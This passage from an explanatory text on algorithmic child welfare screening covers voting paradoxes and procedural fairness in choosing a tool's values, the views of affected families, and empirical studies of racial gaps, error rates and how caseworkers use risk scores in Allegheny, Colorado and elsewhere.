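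The three policies from the earlier example of two groups illustrate a further problem with voting. Policy P gave both groups the same false negative rate. Policies Q and R equalised the false positive rates, Q by raising one group's threshold and R by lowering the other's. A panel could be divided equally among people with three different priorities.

| What this third of the panel wants | First choice | Second | Third |
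|---|---|---|---|
| The fewest investigations | Q | P | R |
| The smallest gap in false negative rates | P | R | Q |
| Equal false positive rates, then the fewest missed children | R | Q | P |

Two thirds of the panel prefer Q to P, two thirds prefer P to R, and two thirds prefer R to Q. Whichever policy the county adopts, two thirds of the panel would prefer the same alternative to it.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one, and asked for four things:

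1. The rule produces a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem states that when there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can meet all four conditions.

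Cheng and colleagues mention the Borda rule as one way to settle disagreements between participants. With three options, a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. The Borda rule breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose three people rank the policies P, R, Q and two rank them R, Q, P. R wins with 7 points to P's 6, although three of the five people prefer P to R. If the county drops Q, which was nobody's first choice, P wins by 3 points to 2. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the result.

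The theorem applies to rankings, so a county could avoid it by asking for ratings instead, but it would have to assume that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's. Choosing a single threshold is also easier than choosing among three different policies. If each person has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote against any alternative. The panel of 100 has a median favourite of 10 percent, so the vote gives a stable result, but the 20 people in the minority have no influence on it.

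### A fair procedure when there is no right answer

If no method of combining people's views is clearly correct, an agency might do better to make its procedure fair. De Fine Licht (2025) argues in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* that some conflicts between fundamental values have no single right solution. The outcome is then acceptable if it comes from a fair procedure, an idea Rawls called pure procedural justice.

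The agency first tries to narrow its options by discarding any dominated system, and any that is worse than another under every reasonable definition of a vague term such as "fairness". In child welfare, the second test may rule out few systems. Policy Q is fairer than P if fairness means equal false positive rates, but less fair if it means equal false negative rates, so both stay on the list.

People then discuss the remaining options and vote. De Fine Licht sets six conditions for this process:

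1. The agency publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
2. Participants rely on evidence and on reasons that others can accept, rather than on self-interest alone.
3. Everyone affected can take part, including groups that agencies usually leave out.
4. Participants cooperate on fair terms, and those who are new to the technology or to this kind of debate get help.
5. People can challenge the decision, and the agency can revise it.
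6. An oversight body enforces these rules.

The framework also divides the work among several of the six candidates. Elected officials and senior administrators set the general policy after consulting the public. Department heads then write the specifications for a particular system, and frontline managers deal with problems in daily use. For a hotline tool, a county council might decide whether the model may use health records, the department head might choose the cut-off, and hotline managers might handle unexpected cases.

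De Fine Licht applies the framework to a tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service that sorts jobseekers by how much help they need to find work. A neural network made correct predictions 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a simpler model that was easier to understand. A difference of two percentage points can affect many people when an agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, but Swedish authorities also have to justify their decisions to the people concerned.

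Arrow's theorem still applies to a vote held after a discussion, and a minority can still lose every time. But discussion may clear up misunderstandings like those in Cheng and colleagues' interviews, and it gives a small group the chance to persuade others. Parents who have been through an investigation might convince the majority that investigations do more harm than it had assumed. A fair process could also reach a terrible decision. De Fine Licht would have those in charge record which values are not open to compromise, but the procedure can't fully settle what belongs on that list, since the list has to be in place before the vote.

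### Plural measures for those who lose the vote

Some official statistics, such as measures of inflation and well-being, depend on value judgements. Many philosophers want these judgements to match the values that a democratic process would choose, an aim that Thoma calls democratic alignment. She accepts it as a basis for decisions but objects to publishing only the measures that fit the majority's values, even if those values were chosen by a fair vote.

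Her example is a family choosing a holiday. One child cares only about being near water, while the brothers care only about ice cream. The children vote on their priorities, ice cream wins, and the parents hand out a dossier that covers only ice cream shops. The outvoted child can accept the result but still has a fair complaint about the dossier, because without facts about beaches, the child can't suggest a compromise or find out whether a brother favours the same place for a different reason.

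A county could make the same mistake. Suppose most residents decide that the worst error is failing to flag a child in danger, and the county publishes only the tool's false negative rate. Parents who object to needless investigations would then have no figures to bring to the next public hearing, while their opponents would have official ones. Those parents would find it harder to change the majority's mind, so the first decision may last long after people's views have changed.

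Thoma recommends two remedies. One is a dashboard that shows several measures without combining them, like New Zealand's, which covers 12 aspects of well-being. The other is an index with adjustable weights, like the Better Life Index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lets users decide how much each of 11 aspects counts. A county could publish both error rates for every group and let residents change the weight on a missed child to see how many more families the tool would flag.

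Someone still has to set the weights. Thoma accepts that policymakers eventually have to weigh everything together, and a hotline can't use a different threshold to match each resident's values. Someone also has to choose what goes on the dashboard, and some of the most important harms never appear in the county's records.

### Whether to build the tool at all

Asking people how to weigh the values in a tool assumes the tool should exist. Stapleton and colleagues asked people affected by the child welfare system whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 participants, without any agency's involvement. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work; some belonged to both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California.

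Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question about whether current tools would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. Twenty-six participants did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Many feared the tools would put more poor, Black and Latino families under surveillance. One mother said parents already had to fight the agency and would now have to fight a computer system too.

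Another participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, argued that six past cases in a family's record show that the system failed six times to help, not that the parents are dangerous. This is a good objection to treating earlier reports as evidence about a parent's character, but it is weaker against using them for prediction, since a family that nobody has helped may still have a child in danger.

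The participants suggested instead putting the money and effort into smaller caseloads, better training, financial help for families and changes to the laws on reporting. Some proposed other uses of data, such as evaluating agencies and foster homes, or advising teachers when a family needs a service rather than a report. Several wanted to use predictions to offer help, but others feared that more contact with services would lead to more reports.

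Opposition in the workshops may not represent the views of everyone affected. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to join. Few participants had been in foster care. Still, the critics included caseworkers and administrators as well as parents.

Stapleton and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to explain why their question matters. On its lower rungs, officials consult people about details, while higher up, people help decide whether a project goes ahead. Researchers who work with an agency can usually ask only about details, but the agency may act on the answers. Stapleton and colleagues could ask whether a project should go ahead because they were independent, but no agency had any reason to follow their advice. Residents can also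 get involved uninvited. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised to block an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the conflict between fairness criteria looks inescapable partly because people examine one decision in isolation and treat everything around it as fixed. He would rather reduce the inequalities that exist before the decision and the damage the decision can do. In child welfare, that could mean helping families pay rent, which might bring the groups' base rates closer together, and offering flagged families help instead of a compulsory investigation.

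The usual reply is that people weigh these values with or without a tool, as Allegheny's screeners did before the AFST. One mother in the workshops, who opposed the tools, made a similar point: "right now without using data analytics, they're still looking at your age". Removing a tool leaves the weights to individual screeners, and parents may find those weights even harder to discover.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a county can avoid the trade-offs by rejecting the tool. But it doesn't show that the tool makes those trade-offs better than the screeners do, and it doesn't fully answer Green or the participants, who want to change the decision itself. Supporters usually compare a tool with a checklist or unaided judgement, while critics compare it with smaller caseloads or money for rent. A county could pay for both a tool and this kind of support. Allegheny paid its developers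 more than $1 million, or about a dollar per resident, which would not have housed many families for long.

A few participants thought a tool could help in the meantime, since wider reforms take years. But a temporary tool could become permanent and make the reforms seem less urgent. Stapleton and colleagues point to model legislation from the ACLU that requires elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before a local agency can use it. A similar law for screening tools would make representatives decide whether to have one before developers had chosen its target or cut-off, so affected families could argue against the tool while the county could still reject it.

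## What happened to the trade-offs when tools were used

Oregon lost little accuracy when it corrected its reunification model, although agencies often assume that treating groups more equally will make a tool less accurate. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reported even smaller losses in four settings. In each, a programme had a fixed number of places, and a model selected who or what should get them.

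| Setting | What the model predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | A jail booking within a year, among people with a history of mental health needs | 12% | 500 people | Racial and ethnic groups |
| San Jose, California | A housing violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | A student not returning to school the next year | 25% | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and the rest |
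| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding website for teachers | An appeal missing its target within four months | 24% | 1,000 appeals | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three were projects with governments. For the fourth, the researchers used public data and imagined a programme to help struggling appeals.

They measured equality by recall, the share of people with the outcome who get a place (1 minus the false negative rate). They measured accuracy by positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of places that go to people with the outcome. To equalise recall, they gave each group its own threshold but kept the total number of places fixed. Unlike Oregon's developers, they set the thresholds on one set of cases and tested them on a later one, and repeated this for five to ten periods in each setting.

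Before the correction, there was a large gap between groups in every setting. In Johnson County, the models found about 50 percent more of the white people who later went to jail than of the others who did, and the gap in El Salvador was as high as 250 percent. The correction greatly reduced the gaps, and the positive predictive value (PPV) never changed by more than one percentage point. Results were less stable for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up about 11 percent of the cases.

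The loss is small because people just above and just below a cut-off have similar chances of the outcome. Suppose 280 of 500 places go to people who would otherwise end up in jail, and the county moves 20 places from people with a 50 percent chance of a booking to people in another group with a 45 percent chance. On average, the number of correct selections falls by one, and the PPV falls from 56 to 55.8 percent. This barely affects accuracy, but it can matter a great deal to the people involved, because on average ten people who were heading for jail lose their place and nine others gain one.

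### Why the impossibility results still hold

These findings are consistent with the theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg, which are about conflicts between fairness criteria. Rodolfa and colleagues measured the conflict between one criterion and accuracy. A tool can have equal recall, lose no accuracy and still violate another criterion. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 children, the county's first tool had equal recall and equal PPV, but its false positive rates were 15 and 6.7 percent.

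Rodolfa and colleagues chose recall because their programmes mostly offered help, so the main worry was failing to reach someone who needed it. They would look at false positives if a decision was punitive. An investigation after a hotline call can help or punish, so a county may care about both kinds of error, and equalising both is much harder.

The programmes in the four settings also had few places. El Salvador could help about 3 percent of its students each year, whereas the AFST's high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of reports in the test data. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that equality involves a larger trade-off when a programme reaches further down the ranking, or when a model predicts much worse for one group. They saw no such trade-off when they varied the number of places in Johnson County, but they did not vary how well the model predicted for each group.

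All of these results come from tests on past records. Amsterdam's correction also looked successful in such tests, but new disparities appeared once the city used the model on real applicants. An agency has to look at the decisions its staff make with a tool to learn how it affects the balance between values.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County commissioned an early evaluation from two Stanford researchers. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They compared trends before and after August 2016, with 17 months of data on the tool in use. Their results suggested that decisions to investigate became more accurate, especially for white children,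 but the data were too limited to be sure. The county acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that such methods are weaker than a randomised trial.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer record, covering 79,725 General Protective Services (GPS) reports made between January 2010 and September 2019 and foster care records up to 2020. They counted a report as Black if it listed any Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children.

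Before the AFST was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap came from differences between the reports, such as the number and ages of the children. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same score, the gap had been 6.4 points and fell by 3.1 points, or nearly half.

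This comparison assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. If the county had made some other effort to reduce disparities in 2016, the researchers would have wrongly credited the AFST with the result. They had no control group for screening decisions because staff must investigate all Child Protective Services (CPS) reports, the only reports the AFST doesn't affect.

For removals, the CPS reports could serve as a control group. Before the AFST, children were removed within three months about 3.5 percentage points more often after GPS reports involving Black children than after those involving white children. Measured against the trend in CPS reports, that gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from roughly no change to a fall of 3.5 points. A simpler comparison over the full period, without the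 control group, gave a similar fall of 1.9 points. Since investigators never see the score, any effect on removals must come from a change in which families they visit.

The overall gap in screening also narrowed sharply at first, then widened again over the next few years. Among reports scoring 18 or more, however, the gap fell by 6 points, or 65 percent, and the reduction lasted. Most of these reports go to investigation by default, so the default probably did more to narrow the gap than the scores themselves.

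The gap can close because staff investigate fewer Black families or because they investigate more white ones. In Allegheny, the tool mainly increased investigations of high-scoring reports, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think a disproportionate number of the families added were high-risk white families. If so, part of the gain in equality came from intruding on more white families. Someone who puts child safety first can welcome that, but it does little for a Black family that wanted to be left alone.

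### Missed children and needless investigations

Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether narrowing the gap had made decisions worse. They counted a report as a false negative if staff screened it out and a court removed a child within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, as an investigation with no removal within six months and as an investigation that confirmed no allegation. The table appears to give each figure as a share of all GPS reports, so the figures are closer to Amsterdam's false positive share than to the error rates defined earlier.

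| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure fell for both groups. Among CPS reports, both kinds of false positive rose over the same period, so a general trend in reporting or removals is unlikely to explain the improvement.

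But the differences in error rates between the groups hardly changed. The gap in missed cases was 1.5 points before and after, and the gap in investigations without a removal went from 5.8 points to 5.6. A county could correctly see clear progress in Allegheny if it wanted equal selection rates, but very little if it wanted equal error rates.

The definitions also favour the tool somewhat. Only a screened-out report can be a false negative, so investigating more high-scoring families almost automatically reduces the number of false negatives. Like any measure based on removals, the definitions also count cases of undiscovered danger and unjustified removal as correct decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often courts remove children without good reason. That may be true of each case that reaches a court, but a tool that sends more families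 to investigators can still lead to more wrongful removals.

Among the reports with the highest scores, staff missed fewer children but carried out more investigations that led to no removal, a trade-off that the overall figures don't show. Investigations that confirmed nothing decreased in every score band. Rittenhouse and colleagues think families were better off overall, because missing a case is very harmful and an investigation may bring services that make a removal unnecessary. But they also say that nobody knows the true harms and benefits of an investigation. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much worse they judge a missed child to be than a needless investigation, the same judgement the county made when it chose its cut-off.

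Two of the three researchers built the AFST under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They also have interests in a company that sells data consulting. They disclose all this and report results unfavorable to the tool, such as the rebound in the screening gap. They estimate that even after the county adopted the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children 6 to 7 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

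### Trials with random assignment

A randomised trial avoids the doubt about what else changed in 2016. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The county's staff meet each weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years, much as the AFST does. The team had no score for the other families. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

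The researchers judged the results by hospital records, which are a much better measure than removals because the agency itself decides which children to remove. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met that threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial but not the way of combining them.

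The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, but with it they picked more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. When an agency moves its threshold, it trades child safety against family privacy. Here the county seems to have gained some safety without investigating more families, which means its old way of choosing families was not on the Pareto frontier.

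The teams did this without following the score. High-scoring children were no more likely to face an investigation when the team could see their scores. Grimon and Mills studied the teams' notes and concluded that the score summarized the family's history, which left staff more time to discuss the new allegation and recent changes at home.

The trial is less informative about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams that didn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams that saw it investigated both groups at about the same rate. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, but not by enough to rule out chance.

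This trial is also linked to the AFST's developers. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the Colorado tool, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and the county received fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Safety seems to have improved in Colorado without more intervention, but in Northampton the gain came with more children entering foster care. People who see foster care as a serious harm in itself may judge the two results differently.

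Risk scores may also affect the outcome of investigations. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that tools used during investigations lowered the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by around 1 percent. The fall was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and among children with low risk. This is evidence against the fear that tools always expose minorities to more intervention. But officials decide whether maltreatment is confirmed, so the fall could mean fewer false accusations or more overlooked abuse.

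### Compared with what?

Two findings about Allegheny seem to contradict each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the AFST reduced the racial gap in investigations, which makes the tool look like a remedy for biased staff. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises work by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who concluded that workers had reduced disparities in the AFST, which makes the tool itself look biased.

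Both can be true, because the researchers used different baselines.

| | Decisions studied | Compared with | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Allegheny staff with the AFST | Allegheny staff before the AFST | Smaller |
| GroupLens | Allegheny staff with the AFST | The AFST's scores alone | Smaller |
| Grimon and Mills | Colorado teams with a score | Colorado teams without one, in the same months | Smaller for low-scoring children, in a small sample |
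| Baron and colleagues | Northampton supervisors with a score | Northampton supervisors without one | No evidence of an increase |

Rough figures for Allegheny fit the idea that staff and the tool together produce a smaller racial gap in investigation rates than either alone. The gap was 10.9 points before the tool and about 7.6 points with staff and the tool together. The ACLU's audit found that the tool labelled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others high-risk, so a county that investigated only those households would have a gap of 13 points. These figures come from different samples, however, and such a county would investigate far fewer families overall.

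Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the score-only baseline is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the AFST to work without people. That is a fair reason not to treat the baseline as a description of the county, but it still shows how much the result depends on staff being willing and able to disagree with the tool. If the county gave supervisors less freedom to override the default, its decisions would move towards that baseline.

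Grimon and Mills made both comparisons in one place. They could not legally base decisions on the score alone, so they estimated what would have happened if they had. By their estimate, this would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose with the score's help. The teams corrected for this, and using the score seems to have helped them correct their own decisions about low-scoring Black children.

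None of these studies compared a tool with smaller caseloads or help with rent, the alternatives that critics in Stapleton's workshops preferred.

### What staff do with a score

The values that designers build into a score affect families only if staff act on it. The closest look at how staff use the score comes from the study of caseworkers' discussions that Eiermann, Wildeman and two colleagues published in January 2026. It was done in Douglas County, Colorado, not in Allegheny or the county in the hospital study. The researchers transcribed recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. Teams with access to the tool were told to discuss the report first, look up the score and then decide.

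Most teams had made up their minds by the time they saw the score. If it matched their judgment, they moved on without questioning it. If it fell in the middle of the scale, they ignored it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so a team could have chosen a level of risk that justified a visit. Nobody in the transcripts did this, and the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

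When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about a new stepfather or a custody dispute. Some of these explanations were sound, since the model had no information about the new report, but others were guesses. Staff had three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

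The score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass new concerns about sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open report on the child. Both changes favoured safety over leaving the family alone. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but the county's own randomised trial also suggested that staff with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues think staff may have been especially worried about missing a child in danger.

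The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and they suggest that this explains why such tools often have modest effects. The hospital study complicates that explanation, because children with scores seem to have come to less harm even though decisions did not track the scores there either. Staff may use a score as a prompt to reconsider the new allegation, which a simple comparison of scores with decisions would miss. The transcripts date from soon after Douglas County introduced its tool, and habits may have changed since.

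If staff ignore scores in the middle of the scale, much of the work on a model's fairness may have no effect on those cases. For example, Oregon's corrected thresholds moved some children between scores of 2 and 3, but a caseworker who found such scores uninformative would have treated those children as before. The choice of default is likely to matter more. Allegheny's largest and most lasting reduction in the screening gap was among reports that staff must investigate unless a supervisor objects. Designers who want a value to affect decisions may need to build it into the protocol as well as the model.

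Staff also apply values that the designers left out. One Allegheny worker quoted by GroupLens thought that a father's prison term from a decade ago had no bearing on his family's present situation. The AFST's jail variable is permanent, so it still counts such a record, but the worker in effect set a time limit on it. Many people would think the worker's view fairer, but another screener might judge the same father differently, and neither judgement is written down where he could challenge it. Staff judgement can also catch technical errors. For a time, a fault caused the AFST to display some incorrect scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study that found screeners less likely to follow those scores than correct ones.

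This safeguard may weaken as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, showed that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had screened calls before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at the same score. Child welfare agencies have high turnover, and Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day, according to Allegheny County (2024). Once a hotline's staff have all only ever worked with a score, their decisions may come to reflect its priorities without anyone having chosen that outcome.

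Firmer rules don't guarantee that staff will follow the designers' values either. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports on two states where caseworkers use risk assessments. In one, most workers made little use of the score. In the other, workers said they could base case decisions only on the score, which the assessment's developers had never intended. Some of them raised or lowered the scores to get the result they thought was right. The agency's files would then show staff agreeing with the assessment in cases where they had overruled it, which would mislead anyone who later used those files to check the tool or train a new one.
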